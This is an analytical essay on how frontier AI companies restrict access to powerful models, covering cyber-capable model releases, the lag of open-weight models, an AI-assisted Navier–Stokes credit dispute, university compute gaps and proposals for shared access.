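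Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it could find flaws in software and exploit them with little human help. At first only Anthropic's staff and a few outside customers could use it. Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing, which gave access for defensive work to companies that run important software, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The project was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, but it also left Anthropic to decide whose software was important. A hospital supplier outside the group had the same need for repairs but could only ask Anthropic for access.

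OpenAI released a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said that a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. On September 1 the company said Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, that level covers a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A security firm in the tester group can offer its clients something that competitors outside the group can't.

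The safety reasons are serious in all three cases, but each restriction also benefits the company that imposes it, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the restriction alone. Better evidence would be whether the company widens access once defenders have had time to prepare, and whether it admits competitors or critics.

### How far behind everyone else is

Restrictions matter less if other developers soon catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the leading models, and Fortune (2026) reports that it was potentially much cheaper to use than the best American ones. Hugging Face said it was forced to use a Chinese model when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so such models already matter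 to people defending themselves.

To see what a lag means, suppose that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every *d* months. A developer that is *L* months behind can then complete only tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If the doubling time *d* is four months, a model four months behind the leader's can do tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(4/4) = 2, and a model seven months behind can do tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. For example, when the leader's model can do a two-day task, a model four months behind can do a one-day task. If AI sped up its own development enough to cut *d* to two months, a four-month lag would be a factor of four.

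A factor of two often matters little. A chemist, for example, can split a two-day analysis into two parts or wait a few months. The gap matters more when the first to finish gets all the benefit, as with a patent, a mathematical discovery or an unknown flaw in a bank's software. Four months is enough time to exploit such a flaw, but it is a short time in which to turn a technical lead into lasting control of a country.

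The estimates could be too small or too large. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, so it may look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use. The estimates could be too large if the laboratories struggle to keep their methods secret. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with the matter say some staff thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could also see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

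### The part of a lead that outsiders can't measure

Epoch and the UK institute can compare only the models they can test, and a laboratory's staff may be using better ones. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, a Lawfare essay by Frazier (2026) and the economist Bharat Chandar, describes OpenAI staff as having models months ahead of what the public can use. Those months must be added to the open-weight lag, as the table does, using a four-month doubling time.

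| Open-weight models trail public models by | Total gap if internal models are no better than public ones | If they are 2 months ahead | If they are 4 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 4.8 times | 6.7 times |

Competitors may also find it harder to copy models that a laboratory uses only internally. The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5. Legal experts consider the practice a grey area. A competitor needs a model's outputs to distil it, so a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself protects it from this kind of copying.

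Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2026) that the public needs to know how companies use their own AI internally and how they test it before release. But the companies withhold some details even from the outsiders they invite in. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic's offer of "employee-like access" to METR excludes its models' architecture, or basic design, because of the risk of leaks.

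Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have unreleased models, and any of them may be level with the others, so an internal model doesn't necessarily put its owner ahead of everyone. The table is therefore a better guide to the gap between a few companies and everyone else than to one company's lead over its closest rival.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

A dispute over fluid mechanics gives the clearest view yet of how an internal model can affect outside researchers. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had worked for most of a year on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, Alpöge has worked at Anthropic since 2024, but Buckmaster calls the project a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved.

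Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed an approach that uses a specially designed outside force to drive a fluid until its speed becomes infinite. On August 15 Buckmaster and Alpöge made this approach work with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. They used several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

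On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its new model to work on every open Millennium problem. It gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force. The agents first solved a version of the Euler problem without a force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof on September 5.

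Buckmaster spoke with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on September 6. The next day he and Alpöge published their results, and Buckmaster released a statement about the conversation. OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started after hearing of his progress, that it had taken the same unusual route, and that he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on his Codex sessions. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had used his work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out the competing accounts, which no independent process has tested.

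| Point in dispute | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human help | Bubeck spoke of very little human input, which turned out to be untrue | The team lacked the expertise in fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics |
| Alpöge's name | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge off the list of authors | Bubeck never asked this about Alpöge's own work, but thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's proof |
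| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat | A very poor choice of words, for which Bubeck apologised |
| The unpublished drafts | Buckmaster doesn't know whether OpenAI used them | Neither its researchers nor its agents saw them |

Sam Altman confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted the effort. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs, although Bubeck said that the company's Euler proof used a totally different method.

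The similarity is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears. By the reasoning Goldman applied to a second expert, it is evidence only if OpenAI was more likely to use this method with the drafts than without them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic approach, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official prize problem also allows a smooth force. If current methods can work only with a force, a model working independently would also have used one. Buckmaster replies that almost nobody else he knew of was trying that approach, and that a model wouldn't find it within days from the problem statement alone.

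Training is harder to rule out. OpenAI wrote that this was unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. A commentary in Popular AI, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), finds no evidence that the pair's private work trained the model. The Next Web lists what could settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and the agents' logs, which only OpenAI can release.

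A rumour about two mathematicians led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars' worth of computing on their subject, and OpenAI then reached a bigger result than theirs by a similar method. Nobody has established that OpenAI used their drafts.

Alpöge's job makes it harder to see this as a contest between independent academics and a company. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. If that is right, both sides had tools that other mathematicians lacked. Bubeck also says he wanted to offer the pair OpenAI's internal model so they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to give it to a rival's employee.

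### When the toolmaker is also a competitor

An AI laboratory can sell a scientist her main research tool, learn from how she uses it, and then use a better version to answer her question, whereas a microscope manufacturer doesn't usually compete with its customers to make discoveries. Mario Rodríguez Mestre had much the same fear after Anthropic announced its enzyme discovery. In neither case could the scientist find out for himself what the company had done.

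Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but by default does not train on data from business products or direct programming access. A university can therefore reduce the risk by buying either of those instead of personal accounts. A scientist who wants to be surer can run an open-weight model on her own computer, but by the earlier arithmetic this at least halves the length of task the model can do.

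None of this would have stopped OpenAI from acting on a rumour. Just knowing that a problem has become solvable helps a laboratory decide where to use its computing power. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that the incentive might now be towards "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community". If mathematicians stop sharing them, they will also lose the chance for colleagues to spot their mistakes early.

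On September 11, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a joint letter about the race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that the AI companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned", since mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand something. Still, Buckmaster and Alpöge got their own result with the same companies' tools. Buckmaster had planned to say the important thing was that a mathematician and an AI model could now do such work in a month.

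*The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains that the law only partly protects researchers who enter unpublished work into an AI model. The company providing the model writes its own terms of service, which may let it keep what users type. Some courts treat a privacy policy as a notice rather than a contract, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading one. Trade secret law may protect valuable unpublished work, but might not if a court decides the researcher gave up secrecy by submitting it to the model. Copyright protects a draft's wording but not its ideas, which are what a competitor would want.

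### Fewer people and smaller computers at universities

AI laboratories are often keenest to hire the people best able to judge their claims. Frazier and Chandar write that friends and colleagues have left academic posts, including at Stanford and the University of Texas, to join AI laboratories. They fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the laboratories build.

AI researchers began moving to industry long before chatbots. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that 21% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The tools are part of the attraction today. Frazier and Chandar cite OpenAI's figure that its median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Researchers who move can also do some good, because they keep their outside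 friendships and academic habits. But they usually can't publish what they see, and their former students lose a teacher.

Leading AI companies have far more computing power than public research groups. In September, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, one of the strongest public machines for AI research in Europe, draws about 5 megawatts, and many research groups share it. The ratio is about 190 to 1, though electricity is only a rough guide to computing power.

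The Navier–Stokes effort gives another measure. Its agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in 88 hours. That is more than 400,000 tokens a second. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the computing cost millions of dollars. Compare this with the $200 monthly ChatGPT plan, which, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by Zvi, buys GPT-6.2 Astra use worth 17.7 times its price, or $3,540. At that rate a mathematician would need

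2,000,000 / 3,540 ≈ 565 months,

or 47 years, to use $2 million worth. OpenAI's costs and its list prices aren't the same thing, so this is only a rough comparison, but it explains why open weights alone wouldn't close the gap. A department that downloaded an equally good model could run a few agents, not ten thousand.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that scientists can be formally free to study anything yet unable to investigate the most advanced systems. They can work on small models but can't reproduce or challenge a company's claims about a large one. Free cloud computing from the same companies helps, but it may steer research towards topics that suit their platforms.

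How much limited access weakens expert checking depends on the kind of research. A Lean proof can take little computing to check, even if it took a lot to find. But a researcher might have to train a large model to check a claim that a new training method makes large models safer.

### Proposals to share access

Public computing is the most direct remedy for universities. Marciniak wants enough of it for researchers to test claims and find risks without depending on the firms they are evaluating. A pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has offered scientists computing time since 2024, but it only partly reduces this dependence because technology companies donate some of its resources. No public programme could match the largest companies' spending, so a more realistic aim would be a machine big enough to repeat a sample of important experiments at a smaller scale.

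Forethought's concern with coups leads to a different proposal, which is to give several independent institutions access to the strongest capabilities. A court judging a president's AI-prepared legal case could use equally good AI to look for weaknesses in the case. Opposition parties could do the same with a government's economic forecasts. These institutions would need systems from more than one company to avoid the hidden bias in 80,000 Hours' merger scenario. Rival laboratories could also inspect each other's models, but a company that opened its model to a rival would help that rival catch up.

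Scientists also need confidentiality. An AI laboratory could promise not to train on unpublished research from any account, to keep that research from its own research teams, and to let an outside auditor inspect the records. Lawyers' duties to their clients are a useful precedent because they apply whatever the contract says. Legislators could create a similar duty for companies that sell AI for research. Under such a duty, Buckmaster would have had an answer about training, but the duty wouldn't cover rumours.

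The obvious objection is that wider access also spreads dangerous capabilities. Suppose that each of 50 partners has a 1% chance a year of letting a model leak, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

With five partners, the risk is about 5%. A dangerous model is harder to contain when more partners have it, just as a plot is harder to keep secret when more insiders know about it. Publishing the weights is riskier still, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

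Companies can avoid some of this by letting people use a model on the company's own computers, where the company can log each use and cut off anyone who misuses it. But a court that relies on such access could lose it while hearing a case against the company. An independent body could decide who gets access and who loses it, leaving the company only the power to intervene in an emergency.

The balance also depends on the capability. Giving every mathematics department the model that solved Navier–Stokes seems unlikely to cause harm if OpenAI could disable its dangerous skills. That would be hard to do, since the same general model may be good at both proofs and hacking. For cyber tools, giving defenders a short head start makes sense, and the strongest case for change concerns who chooses those defenders.

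### Whether a technical lead has become political power

Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for company decisions that work like public rules. He thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Project Glasswing came close to meeting these conditions for companies outside the group. They had no substitute for Mythos until a competitor caught up, and no public authority had set the criteria for choosing partners. Anthropic may have chosen well, but people usually expect a government to decide whose infrastructure to protect first.

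That is real power over others, but narrower than political power over a state. California was still able to sue OpenAI, and Illinois could order audits of AI developers. Even in mathematics, OpenAI depended on others for recognition. A week after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed Navier–Stokes as unsolved. The White House took the American laboratories' side against Moonshot, but governments defended their companies' trade secrets long before AI, so its support may have had nothing to do with a technical lead.

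There is no clear public case of an AI laboratory using a capability that only it had to force a political concession. Leads in capability have lasted months, and several companies share them. A company could gain this kind of leverage if a government needed its unreleased model to protect government networks. The company could then ask for something in return, such as a weaker audit law. Such a bargain might never become public, and the officials involved would need their own experts to judge whether the model was worth the concession.
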